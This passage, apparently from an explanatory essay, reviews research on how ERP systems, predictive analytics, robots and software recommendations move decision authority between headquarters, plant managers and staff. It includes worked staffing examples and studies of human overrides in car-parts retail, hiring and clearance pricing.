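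ERP gave some staff more discretion. A ward used to send a form to the admissions department and wait for it to print the patient's identification labels. With ERP, wards admitted patients themselves and decided how many labels to print. This helped because seriously ill patients need more labels, and the admissions department might not know which patients these were. But the new process also required some departments to make more kinds of decisions, and their staff refused because they saw this as extra work.

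The two papers explain the lack of empowerment differently. Sia and colleagues conclude that management consciously resisted it and worked to get back power that the new system had taken away. The earlier interviews point to a staff shortage, a department structure that had stood for twenty years, and users who didn't want more responsibility. A bigger budget might have helped if the hospital lacked the staff to reorganize, but not if management resisted. The later paper has more evidence, but a survey of users can show only that their discretion didn't grow, not why. The government had also changed hospital funding in a way that required new financial data on each patient, so managers would probably have watched costs more closely with any system.

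In a 2005 field study of a manufacturer that had installed an ERP system, Michael Elmes, Diane Strong and Olga Volkoff found that the shared database gave workers information that helped them do their jobs, and also let other people see what the workers were doing. They called this combination of empowerment and surveillance "panoptic empowerment". In the purchasing example, the supervisor can find a spare bearing at another plant only because that plant records its stock where she can see it, and its staff can see her plant's stock too.

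The same study also describes "reflective conformity". Employees had to follow the standard process more strictly but think harder about it, because a careless entry in one department now caused trouble in others. *The integrating and disciplining tendencies of ERPs*, based on five Australian organizations, likewise found that standard processes joined work together and disciplined it. Some of what these studies call empowerment is knowledge, though, and employees who understood a process better may have had no more decision authority than before.

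### Different results from the same kind of software

Quattrone and Hopper (2005), in *A 'time-space odyssey'*, compared two multinationals and found that the system's effect on control depended on how each firm configured it. One reproduced its existing structure in the software, and its headquarters stayed at a distance from the subsidiaries and kept controlling them through conventional accounting reports.

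The other multinational had a matrix structure, in which managers typically answer to two bosses, such as a country head and a product head. It used ERP to give everyone the same figures at once. Control kept moving from place to place instead of becoming centralized, and managers felt they had only "minimalist" control. A likely reason is that when sales of one product fall in Spain, the country head, the product head and headquarters all see it on the same day, and any of them may act. Before ERP, the country head would have known first and had time to respond.

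The comparison shows that ERP doesn't always centralize authority, but it doesn't show that configuration alone made the difference. A company with a matrix structure already has more than one possible centre, so the two companies might have diverged even with identical settings.

Davenport's examples raise the same difficulty. Monsanto standardized 85% of the data in its system and went from 24 coding schemes for suppliers to one. Hewlett-Packard, whose divisions were traditionally independent, let each one install SAP its own way and shared only a small amount of financial data. Its managers expected to spend well over a billion dollars on the installations. Both companies could have put their existing habits into the software, as Robey's work on earlier systems would suggest, and HP's choice shows how much it could cost to keep divisions independent.

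A company may also want the same project to centralize and decentralize. *Implementing multi-site ERP projects* describes how Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, set out to centralize with SAP but also wanted it to encourage decentralization and local adjustment.

Standard processes are particularly awkward for multinationals that let subsidiaries adapt to local markets. According to *Succeeding in Process Standardization*, these processes disturb the financial control relationship between headquarters and subsidiaries. In these companies, headquarters typically sets a profit target and lets the local manager decide how to meet it. If headquarters also dictates the method, a manager who misses the target can reasonably blame the method.

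### Working around the system

A standard process controls people only if they use it as intended. Boudreau and Robey (2005), in *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, studied a large government agency after it installed an ERP system meant to transform how it worked. At first, employees used the system as little as possible. Later they used it more, but worked around its constraints. Boudreau and Robey call these phases "inertia" and "reinvention".

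Employees moved from one to the other through what the researchers call improvised learning. According to an earlier abstract of the work (Robey, 2003), this made up for ineffective formal training. Project leaders, colleagues and "power users", who knew the system well, encouraged people to learn it. So the people who drew the agency's staff into using the system also helped them become skilled enough to work around its constraints.

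The supervisor with the broken conveyor could work around the system in several ways. She could enter the bearings as two $900 orders, each under her limit. She could phone the local dealer anyway, and ask the distributor to supply the parts and bill for them. Or she could keep a spreadsheet of what is really in the storeroom and update the official stock count once a month. Each workaround gives her back some real authority over purchases or stock, but also puts her at risk. The log would show two orders for the same part on the same morning, and if something goes wrong, she will have broken a rule that didn't exist before.

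Workarounds also damage the data. A headquarters that plans production from month-old stock figures has less control than it appears to, as JHM's headquarters learned from the Athens plant. *The Control Devolution* (Hanseth, Ciborra and Braa, 2001) makes a broader claim based on the introduction of SAP at a large Norwegian company. It argues that firms buy ERP to gain control over complex global organizations, but that ERP makes those organizations drift faster because its side effects keep forcing new compromises.

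That may be too strong as a general rule. The wards in Singapore used the system to admit patients, and Monsanto did get its suppliers onto a single set of codes. The agency study supports only the narrower claim that strict software doesn't guarantee strict use. It covers a single government agency, where employees may have had more room to avoid the system than workers at a company would.

### Why the plant survey found more autonomy

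The hospital and agency studies seem to conflict with the survey of manufacturers largely because they cover different people's decisions. The survey covered plant managers' large decisions, while the hospital research was mostly about staff who handle patient records, and the agency research about people using an administrative system.

Closer control of small purchases may help a plant manager win more say over large ones. Tang and colleagues argue that visibility lets managers delegate decisions without losing control completely. They expect this mostly where a firm redesigns its work along with the software. They expect a firm that only moves its old procedures onto a new system to gain little beyond surveillance. The hospital fits the second prediction. When they published, they were still testing the first at Singapore's prison service.

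The studies also covered organizations at different times after installation. The agency's employees changed their behavior over time, so interviews at the hospital seven months after installation may have missed later changes. The survey compared firms with and without ERP, regardless of the system's age.

Some of the conflict remains. In Garicano's model, people who can get information more easily settle more problems themselves. Hospital staff could get information more easily, but few gained decision authority. The model leaves out managers who want to keep authority and employees who don't want more of it, and the research suggests the hospital had both. This weakens the usual explanation for the survey's finding about plant managers, but doesn't refute the finding itself.

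The two multinationals raise the possibility that the survey's small average effect hides opposite changes, with ERP giving plants much more freedom in some companies and taking it away in others. If so, the average would be a poor guide to what the next company should expect.

### Process owners, the ERP team, consultants and the vendor

When a firm standardizes how it buys things, someone has to decide what the standard is. Companies often give this job to a process owner, a senior manager responsible for a single process, such as purchasing, across every plant and division. The process owner decides what information a plant supervisor must enter and when an order needs a second signature, but usually isn't the supervisor's boss and may never visit the plant. Authority has therefore moved sideways, from plant and division managers to process owners, as well as up the hierarchy.

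Elf Atochem North America, a chemicals company that Davenport describes at length, had 12 business units that each scheduled their own production and managed their own stock. When it installed SAP, the company created the post of demand manager, who forecast sales, assessed plant capacity and the profitability of each customer's account, and wrote detailed production plans. The job couldn't have existed earlier because the information it required was scattered across the company. Elf Atochem also merged the units' customer-service departments into one and removed layers of staff who had passed information between incompatible systems, much as Leavitt and Whisler had expected forty years before.

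The central ERP team settles most of the details. Elf Atochem's had 60 people and reported to a member of the executive committee, with "super users" from the business units to advise on configuration and train their colleagues. The team gave every unit the same configuration, one unit at a time. The second unit shipped its products in bulk, which the system didn't properly support, so the team changed the system and made the new version the standard for everyone. Units could still influence the rules, but they had to persuade the team. Users had less success at the Singapore hospital. The project limited how many reports they could have customized, so some managers lost their old performance reports and tracked staff by hand. One user who had been outspoken about the configuration was told to "tone down", and said afterwards, "if things go wrong I don't care".

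Consultants influence the settings because they know the options better than the client, though they usually know the client's work less well. Davenport estimated that businesses were spending $10 billion a year on enterprise systems and that consulting probably doubled the figure. Elf Atochem needed only nine outside consultants, far fewer than usual, and expected its own employees to understand the system after the consultants left. A firm that relies more on outsiders may end up with approval rules that none of its employees can explain.

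The vendor decides which options the configuration tables contain, though it never sees the supervisor's order. One executive told Davenport, "SAP isn't a software package; it's a way of doing business." By 1998 almost every company in the personal computer, semiconductor and petrochemical industries was installing the same package, so rivals were adopting similar processes from one supplier. Suppliers of AI agents could come to hold a similar position.

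Companies could reject ERP or replace parts of it with their own software. Air Products and Chemicals decided against ERP because the cost might have forced it to raise its prices. Compaq bought a package but wrote its own programs for forecasting demand and managing orders, where it hoped to do better than its competitors. This cost considerably more than using the vendor's modules. But Davenport thought a petrochemical firm would find it hard to survive without an enterprise system, because companies in that industry routinely exchanged data electronically.

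## Predictive analytics in American factories

Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more say in firms that used ERP. For predictive analytics, the largest study, Labro, Lang and Omartian's *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (2023), found the reverse in a sample of more than 25,000 American factories. Where plants relied more on analytics, headquarters delegated fewer decisions to plant managers and took more control over which data the plants gathered. Those plants also had smaller payrolls for managers.

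### What the survey asked

The data come from the Census Bureau's 2015 management survey, which firms must answer by law. Respondents reported how often their plant relied on statistical models that forecast things like demand, production or staffing. They could tick daily, weekly, monthly, yearly or never for 2015 and, from memory, for 2010.

Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran worked with the Census Bureau to add a question about predictive analytics to its survey of American factories. *The Power of Prediction* (2021) reports that 73% of plants used predictive analytics in 2010 and 80% in 2015. Most used it only yearly or monthly. A yearly forecast can inform a budget, a price list or a hiring plan, but it can't guide daily production. Machine learning was still rare in American manufacturing in 2018, so most of these forecasts probably came from older statistical methods.

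Labro and colleagues measured delegation by who decided on hiring, promotions, pay, advertising, prices, new products and capital spending. The capital spending measure is coarse. The U.S. Census Bureau's draft form has five bands for what a plant may spend without permission, and one of them runs from $10,000 to $99,999. If headquarters cut a plant's limit from $90,000 to $15,000, the answer wouldn't change, so the study may have missed some centralization.

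The findings on delegation probably rest on far fewer than 25,000 plants. Plants on the same site as headquarters skip the delegation questions, and they account for nearly half of the records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used.

### What changed where plants used more analytics

The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* describes the findings most fully, and *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (2019), an earlier version of the study, adds some detail on operations.

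| Subject | What went with more use of analytics |
|---|---|
| Hiring, promotion and pay | Headquarters decided more and the plant manager less |
| Prices, advertising and new products | Headquarters decided more and the plant manager less |
| Which data to collect | Headquarters had more control |
| Managers at the plant | Lower total pay |
| Production targets | More accurate, longer-term, more closely linked to the whole company's results, and known to more employees |
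| Bonuses, promotions and dismissals | Followed measured performance more closely |
| Shop-floor workers | More part-time, temporary and cross-trained staff, with little change in total numbers |
| Operations | More shipments, less inventory and fewer kinds of product |

The Kenan Institute's account gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it doesn't show whether a typical plant manager lost a great deal of authority or only a little. The finding that targets were "more accurate" also rests on some interpretation, because the nearest question on the form asks how much effort it took to reach the targets, from not much to extraordinary. The answer is the respondent's opinion and doesn't compare the target with what the plant produced.

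Labro and colleagues found that performance pay grew stronger at the plants. They had expected it to weaken, because it makes less sense to reward a plant manager for the outcome if headquarters sets the prices and decides how many people to hire. One likely reason it grew stronger is that a good forecast makes a target fairer. The target can allow in advance for an industry-wide fall in demand that might otherwise cost the manager a bonus.

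Managers at these plants therefore had less say in decisions but were held more strictly accountable for results. Labro told the Kenan Institute that analytics also speeds up the dismissal of underperforming managers. A manager who has to accept headquarters' staffing plan and then misses the production target could reasonably blame the plan, but may struggle to prove it was at fault.

More employees knew the plant's targets, which shows that information can move down the hierarchy while authority moves up. These employees were also more likely to work irregular hours, filling in on specific tasks when needed. Labro calls this the "uberization" of the manufacturing workforce.

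### How a forecast weakens the plant manager's position

Before the study, there was good reason to expect analytics to decentralize decisions, because sensors produce detailed data at the plant and the people there can act on it fastest. There was also an argument that analytics would centralize decisions, because a forecast is a number that is easy to send to headquarters. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, a forecast turns part of the plant manager's specific knowledge into general knowledge. Labro describes the data as "a substitute for the private informational advantage of the plant manager".

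Suppose a firm must decide how many workers a pump factory will need next year. The factory manager's estimate is typically off by 5 workers, and headquarters' estimate is off by 15. But the manager asks for 8 more workers than she thinks she needs, because a shortage would hurt her results and headquarters pays for most of the idle time. If large errors cost the firm disproportionately, a simple measure of the loss is the square of the error. If the manager decides, the expected loss is her typical error squared plus her padding squared, or 25 + 64 = 89. If headquarters decides, it is 15 squared, or 225, so the firm should let the manager decide.

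| Situation | Manager's typical error | Manager's padding | Headquarters' typical error | Loss if manager decides | Loss if headquarters decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 5 | 8 | 15 | 89 | 225 |
| Both see a forecast | 4 | 8 | 7 | 80 | 49 |
| Both see a forecast, and her pay depends on total profit | 4 | 4 | 7 | 32 | 49 |

In the second row, the manager still knows more than headquarters, but headquarters should make the decision anyway because its remaining ignorance now costs the firm less than her padding does. Labro and colleagues propose this mechanism. Demand forecasts let headquarters change prices, advertising and the product range without relying on people at the plant, and staffing forecasts let it do the same with hiring.

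In the third row, the firm can also measure the plant's results well enough to make her pay for idle workers. She then pads less, so the firm should hand the decision back to her. Labro and colleagues found tighter rewards alongside less delegation, which suggests headquarters' gain in knowledge outweighed the improvement in managers' incentives. In the example, if the new pay scheme had cut her padding only from 8 to 6, her loss would have been 52 and headquarters would have kept the decision. Alternatively, firms may have tightened rewards to make sure managers carried out plans headquarters had already made.

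Headquarters has another reason to use forecasts centrally. If two plants make the same pump, only someone who sees both forecasts can decide which should hire. In her earlier study of IT purchasing, McElheran found that firms centralized more where coordination between their sites was valuable. Her results also varied a good deal between sites of the same firm, so a company might let one plant make its own hiring decisions and decide for another.

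### Measuring results and measuring conduct

A firm that can measure an employee's results well can leave the methods to the employee, while a firm that can measure conduct can specify the methods itself. The economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard showed this difference in two studies of American trucking, published in 2003 and 2004.

Truck drivers spend most of their working day where no supervisor can see them. A driver who wants a long lunch can speed to make up for it. The goods still arrive on time, but the truck burns more fuel and wears out sooner. One solution is for the driver to own the truck. Owner-operators pay for their own fuel and repairs, so the carrier can delegate the driving without needing to know how they drive.

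In the late 1980s, trucking companies began installing computers in their trucks. The simpler kind recorded speed, idling and hard braking for a supervisor to check after the trip. Baker and Hubbard found that as on-board computers spread, drivers owned fewer of the trucks, particularly on hauls where drivers had the most to gain from driving in ways that harmed the truck. Because companies could now measure how employees drove, they could pay them to drive well and no longer needed them to own the truck. The shift away from driver ownership also moved decisions about repairs and which loads to accept from drivers to the company.

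Their other study looked at whether companies carried goods in their own trucks or hired a carrier. The features that monitored drivers pushed work towards companies' own fleets. The more advanced computers could also report a truck's location and pass messages to its driver, and these features pushed work towards hired carriers. Carriers have many customers, so their dispatchers gain more from knowing which truck is nearest to the next load.

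The shift towards companies' own fleets also shows how monitoring one part of a job can leave room for discretion in another. Drivers in these fleets often have other duties, such as unloading goods, checking the customer's stock or dealing with complaints, and it is hard to reward all of this work fairly. Once a computer monitors the driving, the company has less reason to worry that a driver with several duties will neglect the truck.

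Trucking isn't a perfect guide to factories, because drivers who own their trucks are much more independent than most plant managers. But it helps to separate two uses of factory data. A forecast of what a plant should ship this year gives headquarters a standard for judging results. Sensor data showing that a machine stood idle for forty minutes on a Wednesday let headquarters see how the plant is run, and managers there may be tempted to phone and ask why. The survey question on analytics doesn't distinguish between these uses, and a firm may do both.

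### The test based on government demands for data

Headquarters might have bought forecasting software because it was already centralizing, but Labro and colleagues found that their results also held in a comparison based on increased government demands for data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used similar information to study productivity. They point out that regulators often require factories to collect data. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, makes paper mills and oil refineries install equipment that continuously monitors their emissions. To comply, a plant has to buy sensors and storage and train people to analyse the readings, which makes it cheaper to forecast other things. Because the rule is meant to control emissions, not productivity, it should affect productivity mainly through better use of data.

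In the survey, about 25% of plants reported that government rules or agencies had at least some influence over what data they collected. These plants used predictive analytics more often, by about a third of a step on a scale where one step separates yearly from monthly use. This government influence is a much stronger instrument for predictive analytics than a firm's distance from Walldorf is for ERP.

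The evidence from regulation is less convincing for decision authority than for productivity, because regulation can itself be a reason to centralize. A plant that breaks an emissions rule can bring fines and bad publicity on the whole company, so headquarters may send in its own compliance staff and start approving the plant's equipment purchases, even if nobody at the plant has ever made a forecast. This objection applies less to decisions about advertising and prices, which have little to do with emissions, so a test limited to those decisions would be more persuasive.

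Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention the aluminium company Alcoa, where Paul O'Neill made safety the priority when he became chief executive in the late 1980s. The accident data also provided information about equipment and working practices, and the company linked the new measures to managers' pay. Safety and productivity both improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the case to show that data collected for safety can improve operations, but O'Neill also used the data to control plants more closely. It would be hard to separate the effect of the data from that of O'Neill by comparing Alcoa's plants.

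### What the comparisons leave open

The survey covers only 2010 and 2015, so it can't show whether the forecasts or the loss of authority came first at plants that changed in between. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check the order for productivity because the Census Bureau has output figures for every year. Plants that adopted analytics between 2010 and 2015 did no better than non-users until 2013, pulled ahead by 2014 and had caught up with the early adopters by 2016. There is no comparable yearly record of who sets a plant's prices.

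Firms may also change several things at once. When one manufacturer buys another, the new owner often brings its own software and approval rules in the same year. The acquired plant then starts using forecasts and loses authority over hiring, even if neither change caused the other.

The fall in the number of products suggests that firms may have simplified their plants first, and that this led to both analytics and centralization. A plant that makes five kinds of pump instead of thirty is easier to forecast and to run from a distance. Labro and colleagues found the greatest use of analytics in stable industries, which fits this account, as does Robey's argument that a predictable market favours central decisions with or without a computer. It is plausible that stability allowed firms to centralize decisions and that forecasts reduced the work involved.

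Respondents gave their 2010 answers from memory five years later. Someone who resents headquarters may remember 2010 as a time of fewer forecasts and more freedom, which would create the pattern the researchers found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results for productivity when they kept only respondents who had been in place since before 2010, but this check addresses poor memory, not nostalgia.

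### Where analytics pays

Plants with predictive analytics sold 1.45% to 2.87% more than similar plants without it, or $464,000 to $918,000 more a year for an average plant with sales of about $32 million. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain went to plants with a large stock of computing equipment, an educated workforce, or a production line designed for steady flow, so firms may not all end up centralizing around forecasts.

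A steady-flow plant makes large volumes of a few products on expensive machines. Last month's data are a good guide to next month, and a forecast that prevents a breakdown saves a lot of money. A job shop, which makes small batches to order, gains much less from predictive analytics because its work keeps changing. Zannetos and Sertel would also have expected local judgment to survive in job shops, since people there learn what works by trying it. Fewer than 1% of plants a year switched to steady-flow production, so a firm can't easily change its type of plant to suit its software.

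In a draft dated June 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that plants gained more from analytics if they had more managers or if their managers tracked more performance measures. Plants that used analytics maintained their number of managers over time. This is hard to reconcile with Labro and colleagues, who used the same survey and found lower managerial payroll. Payroll can fall while headcount holds steady if a plant replaces its managers with lower-paid ones, which Garicano's model would predict when managers no longer need to know as much. But the Kenan Institute describes a reduced need for managers at the plant, not only lower pay, so some disagreement remains.

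The evidence on workers doesn't point to centralization either. *Data in Action* (Brynjolfsson and McElheran, 2016) covers more than 18,000 American plants in 2005 and 2010. It examines the broader practice of tracking data and using it to guide decisions, with or without forecasting. After adopting the practice, plants had value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other bought-in inputs) about 3% higher than plants that hadn't adopted it. In some industries, the benefit appeared to be larger where plants delegated some decisions to frontline workers.

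This is consistent with Labro and colleagues, because the two studies follow different people's authority. A firm can take pricing away from the plant manager and also let a machine operator stop the line when a reading looks wrong. The 2016 study is also about which arrangement performs best, while Labro and colleagues describe what firms did. Firms don't always choose the best arrangement, particularly if headquarters makes the choice.

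### Swiss personnel decisions and Canadian robots

Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, studied Swiss organizations and found the opposite of what Labro and colleagues did. Organizations that used HR analytics, which applies personnel data to questions such as whom to hire or who is likely to leave, had more decentralized operational and strategic decisions.

In Lehmann's account, HR analytics can centralize decisions by shrinking the local manager's advantage in information or by taking over the decision. It can also encourage delegation by giving local managers new information and by making it easier to see whether people are working as the firm would like. Economists call the difficulty of seeing this the hidden action problem. When it shrinks, a firm can delegate more safely, as in the third row of the staffing example. Lehmann's results suggest that the forces favouring delegation were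 stronger in Switzerland.

The comparison adjusts for measured differences between organizations that use HR analytics and those that don't. Lehmann's method models both which organizations adopt HR analytics and how their other characteristics relate to decision authority, and it works if either model is right. It can't adjust for unmeasured differences, such as having a founder who trusts her staff and also likes new software. An organization that already delegates may also adopt HR analytics to keep track of people it doesn't supervise closely, in which case delegation led to the analytics.

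The kind of organization might explain the difference between the two studies. The type of decision can't explain it, because Labro and colleagues found that decisions about hiring and pay also moved to headquarters. The American finding concerns factories with a separate headquarters that can receive forecasts. Many organizations have only one site, where the people at the top can already see much of what local managers see. In those organizations, HR analytics may be more useful for informing lower-level managers.

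Robots produced a third pattern. *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, by Jay Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu, followed Canadian firms from 2000 to 2015. Firms that invested in robots employed more people but fewer managers, and each remaining manager had more people reporting to them. Managers lost some decisions to people above them in the hierarchy and others to people below.

Dixon, Hong and Wu think this happened partly because robots do the same thing every time. A manager who used to check whether welders followed the procedure has less to check when a robot does the welding. Robots also left firms with fewer middle-skilled workers and more high- and low-skilled ones, which may have changed managers' work. Labro and colleagues' results for plant managers are consistent with half of this pattern, and Brynjolfsson and McElheran's results for frontline workers hint at the other half.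 None of these studies shows the whole pattern for analytics.

### Why ERP and analytics may point in opposite directions

Labro and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the finding that plant managers in firms with ERP had more autonomy. The distinction between large and small decisions helped to explain why the ERP survey and the hospital study differed, but it doesn't help here, because the ERP survey and Labro and colleagues' survey both asked about hiring, investment, new products and sales or marketing.

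A better explanation is that ERP and predictive analytics help different people most. ERP mainly shows what is happening now, such as which parts are in stock and which orders are late. The plant manager can use this immediately because she also knows the machines and the people. A forecast condenses years of records into a figure that someone who has never visited the plant can use. Building one also takes a specialist, and a firm with twenty plants will probably hire its statisticians at headquarters rather than at each plant.

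In the staffing example, suppose that before ERP the manager's typical error is 14, because even she can't see the full order book, while headquarters' is 15 and her padding is still 8. Her loss is 260 and headquarters' is 225, so headquarters should decide. If ERP cuts her error to 6 and headquarters' to 12, her loss falls to 100 and headquarters' to 144, so the decision should move to the plant. If forecasting software later cuts her error to 5 and headquarters' to 7, her loss falls to 89 and headquarters' to 49, so the decision should move back to headquarters. Both systems give everyone better information, but ERP helps the manager more and forecasting software helps headquarters more.

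If this is right, the same firm could have delegated more after installing ERP and less after adding analytics, which often relies on ERP records. Nobody has followed a large group of firms through both changes. The ERP survey compared different firms in 2006, and the Census survey's data begin in 2010. The apparent conflict could also come from how the two surveys measured delegation. The ERP survey used conversations with trained interviewers, while the Census survey used a form that a senior plant manager or accounting expert typically filled in.

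A forecast also leaves the plant manager less to decide than an ERP record does. If an ERP screen shows 300 filters in stock, she still has to decide what to do about it. A forecast that the plant will need 392 workers largely settles how many to employ, and if headquarters budgets for that number, she has to argue for any other. How much authority she keeps then depends on whether she may override the forecast and what happens to her if she does and is wrong.

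## Who may overrule a software recommendation

When a program proposes an order, a price or a hire, the right to override it shows who has real authority. Suppose a program recommends that a shop order 60 cartons of milk, and the store manager wants 80. Firms can handle this in four ways:

| Arrangement | What the manager can do | Who mostly has real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Order 80 | The manager, if she has time to check |
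| Override with a stated reason | Order 80 after giving a reason, such as a street festival | The manager, within limits set by whoever reads the reasons |
| Override by a few named people | Ask a planner at headquarters to change the order | The planner |
| No override | Order 60 | Whoever sets the program's rules |

Typing a reason for overriding a recommendation takes little time for one item, but a manager with 300 items to order may accept most recommendations to avoid the typing. A small change to a screen can therefore shift real authority away from her, even though she keeps her formal right to override.

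Firms also change who decides. A lender described in *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) left loan decisions to its staff until 2020 and to an AI model from 2021 to mid-2023. It then returned them to loan officers, who saw the model's recommendation and could approve loans it would reject. The lender wanted to reach more clients whose prospects didn't show up in the data. An organization can also limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models this limit as a budget, in which using an override today leaves fewer for later. It found that caseworkers who placed people in housing overrode the default more freely when places were open.

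### The selection problem

Suppose the store manager overrides the program only in unusual weeks, such as during a festival. Her orders are off by an average of 10 cartons in ordinary weeks, when she accepts the program's recommendation, and 25 in festival weeks, when she overrides it. The program's own orders might have been off by 40 in festival weeks, so the larger error doesn't show that her overrides did harm. The log doesn't record what would have happened if she had accepted the recommendation.

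Comparing overridden recommendations with accepted ones can mislead because of the selection problem: people choose which recommendations to override, so the two groups of cases differ. The error can go in either direction. For example, a recruiter who hires only the most impressive low-scoring applicants may find that they do as well as high scorers, which makes the test look useless even if it isn't. In lending, a firm never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

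The cleanest solution is to let people propose overrides as usual, then apply a random subset of them. Few firms will do this, so most studies have to use weaker methods.

### The car-parts retailer

Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole studied an American car-parts retailer and summarized the results in the FM magazine article *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. The retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average store has room for only about 25,000. A predictive model chooses the parts most likely to sell at each of thousands of stores, and a handful of managers may change its choices.

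In one product category, these managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions. The researchers judged that the managers chose correctly 53% of the time. In 38% of decisions they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved. The article stresses the value of human judgment, but its figures imply that roughly four out of five overrides were mistakes.

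Whether an override counts as good depends on how the researchers scored it. According to AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024), they counted an override as good if it anticipated a change in the model's own estimate of how likely a part was to sell within three months. This method lets researchers score accepted and overridden recommendations the same way, even for parts that no store stocked. But it uses the model's later estimate to judge its earlier one, so a manager who knew something the model never captured would be counted as wrong.

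The managers' overrides improved decisions on new parts, which had little sales history, and on parts with volatile demand, but the managers did not focus much on these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, roughly the difference between overriding 50% and 48% of the time.

Managers' overrides did the most harm in stores that belonged to independent owners. When managers overrode the model for company-owned stores, they removed a recommended part only 7% of the time, compared with 37% for independent stores. The owners were short of cash, or at least careful with it, and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. The retailer's managers had the formal right to override, but the owners apparently exercised some of it through them. An owner may have had good reason to refuse a slow-selling part, even if the retailer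 lost a sale. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, so that owners pay for a part only once a customer has bought it.

It also mattered who held the right to overrule the software. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023) reports that stock-planning specialists made worse decisions than generalists, such as sales managers. Seniority and years in the job made no difference. The better analysts had more contact with store owners, who had information missing from the model but were also the source of the pressure to cut stock.

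### Experiments with buyers' overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, addressed the selection problem with an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose program flagged poorly selling products for removal. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the program's choices. For 12 months, the retailer followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, so the researchers could compare the same decision with and without the override.

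Car-parts stores that followed the retailer's buyers instead of the software were 5.77% less profitable, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). But for products new to the market, following the buyers raised profit by more than 23%. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, so a retailer has almost no sales records for them. Buyers could ask the manufacturers who supply the dealers which parts are selling.

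In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele describe a later experiment in which a spare-parts chain made 4.92% more profit when buyers could adjust the demand forecast than when it relied on the algorithm alone. The buyers changed an input to the algorithm, which then worked out the stock, whereas in the earlier experiment they had vetoed its final decision. This division of work may explain the better result, since buyers know about demand but can't easily plan stock for hundreds of stores. A larger share of new products can't explain it, because 97% of the products were established.

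Nearly all of the gain came from the fifth of products with the highest total margins. Buyers made larger changes to established products with high margins than to those with low margins, and may have thought harder about them. On some low-margin products, buyers' changes slightly reduced profit.

Having private information isn't enough to improve a forecast, as Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele show in a web appendix. Let *ε* be the program's error and *η* the buyer's change. The variance of the new error, which measures how widely it scatters, is

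var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2·cov(*ε*, *η*)

The second term is always positive, because any change adds some noise. The buyer helps only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it, so she must tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. If the program is typically off by 10 units and her typical change is 6, the correlation between her changes and its errors must be below −0.3. A buyer who is right only slightly more often than chance would make the forecast worse. In the experiment, the buyers' changes added about 2,360 to the variance and their corrections removed about 4,130, so the buyers improved the forecasts overall.

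Researchers disagree about when such corrections work. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) studied forecasts for about 1,888 retail products and found that people improved them most when uncertainty was low and the forecasts were made far in advance. The car-parts study found that corrections helped most when uncertainty was high. When demand is volatile, people may improve on the software only if they can ask someone what is coming, as the parts buyers could.

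### Hiring against a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that were filling similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms bought an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. They encouraged their recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

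The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare hires with and without it. The test lengthened stays by about 25%.

Hiring a yellow applicant over a green one counted as an exception, as did hiring a red one over a yellow or green. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired over three greens, which makes three exceptions. The most she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average across the firms was 22%.

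Recruiters who made more exceptions to the software's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job stays about 6% shorter. A firm whose recruiters were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its hires about 15% longer than one whose recruiters were all at the 90th.

Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location who had similar applicants. They did not compare yellow and green hires directly because recruiters presumably saw something in the yellows they chose, which would have biased the comparison. If recruiters made exceptions only when their judgment was more accurate than the test, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires. Instead, they had worse hires, which suggests that bias or error caused many of the exceptions.

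The data show hires but not job offers, so if every green applicant turns the job down and the recruiter hires a yellow one, the hire wrongly looks like an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely.

Recruiters sometimes passed over an applicant and then hired that person in a later month. Greens hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, which could be chance. Exceptions brought no clear improvement in output per hour at the firms that recorded it, so there is no clear sign that recruiters were trading long stays for faster workers.

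This is good evidence that these recruiters overrode the test too often, though no firm checked by taking away their right to override it. The recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager who works with her hires every day, or who fills more complex jobs, might do better.

### Clearance prices at Zara and discounts at Zalando

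Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, tracked managers' overrides of a pricing program at the Spanish clothing chain Zara through seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. The program recommended price cuts to the manager responsible for each country, and a 2008 pilot had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers had to use the program but could override it, and they followed 61% of its recommendations in the winter 2010 sale. Managers at franchises, who didn't have to use it, followed 46%.

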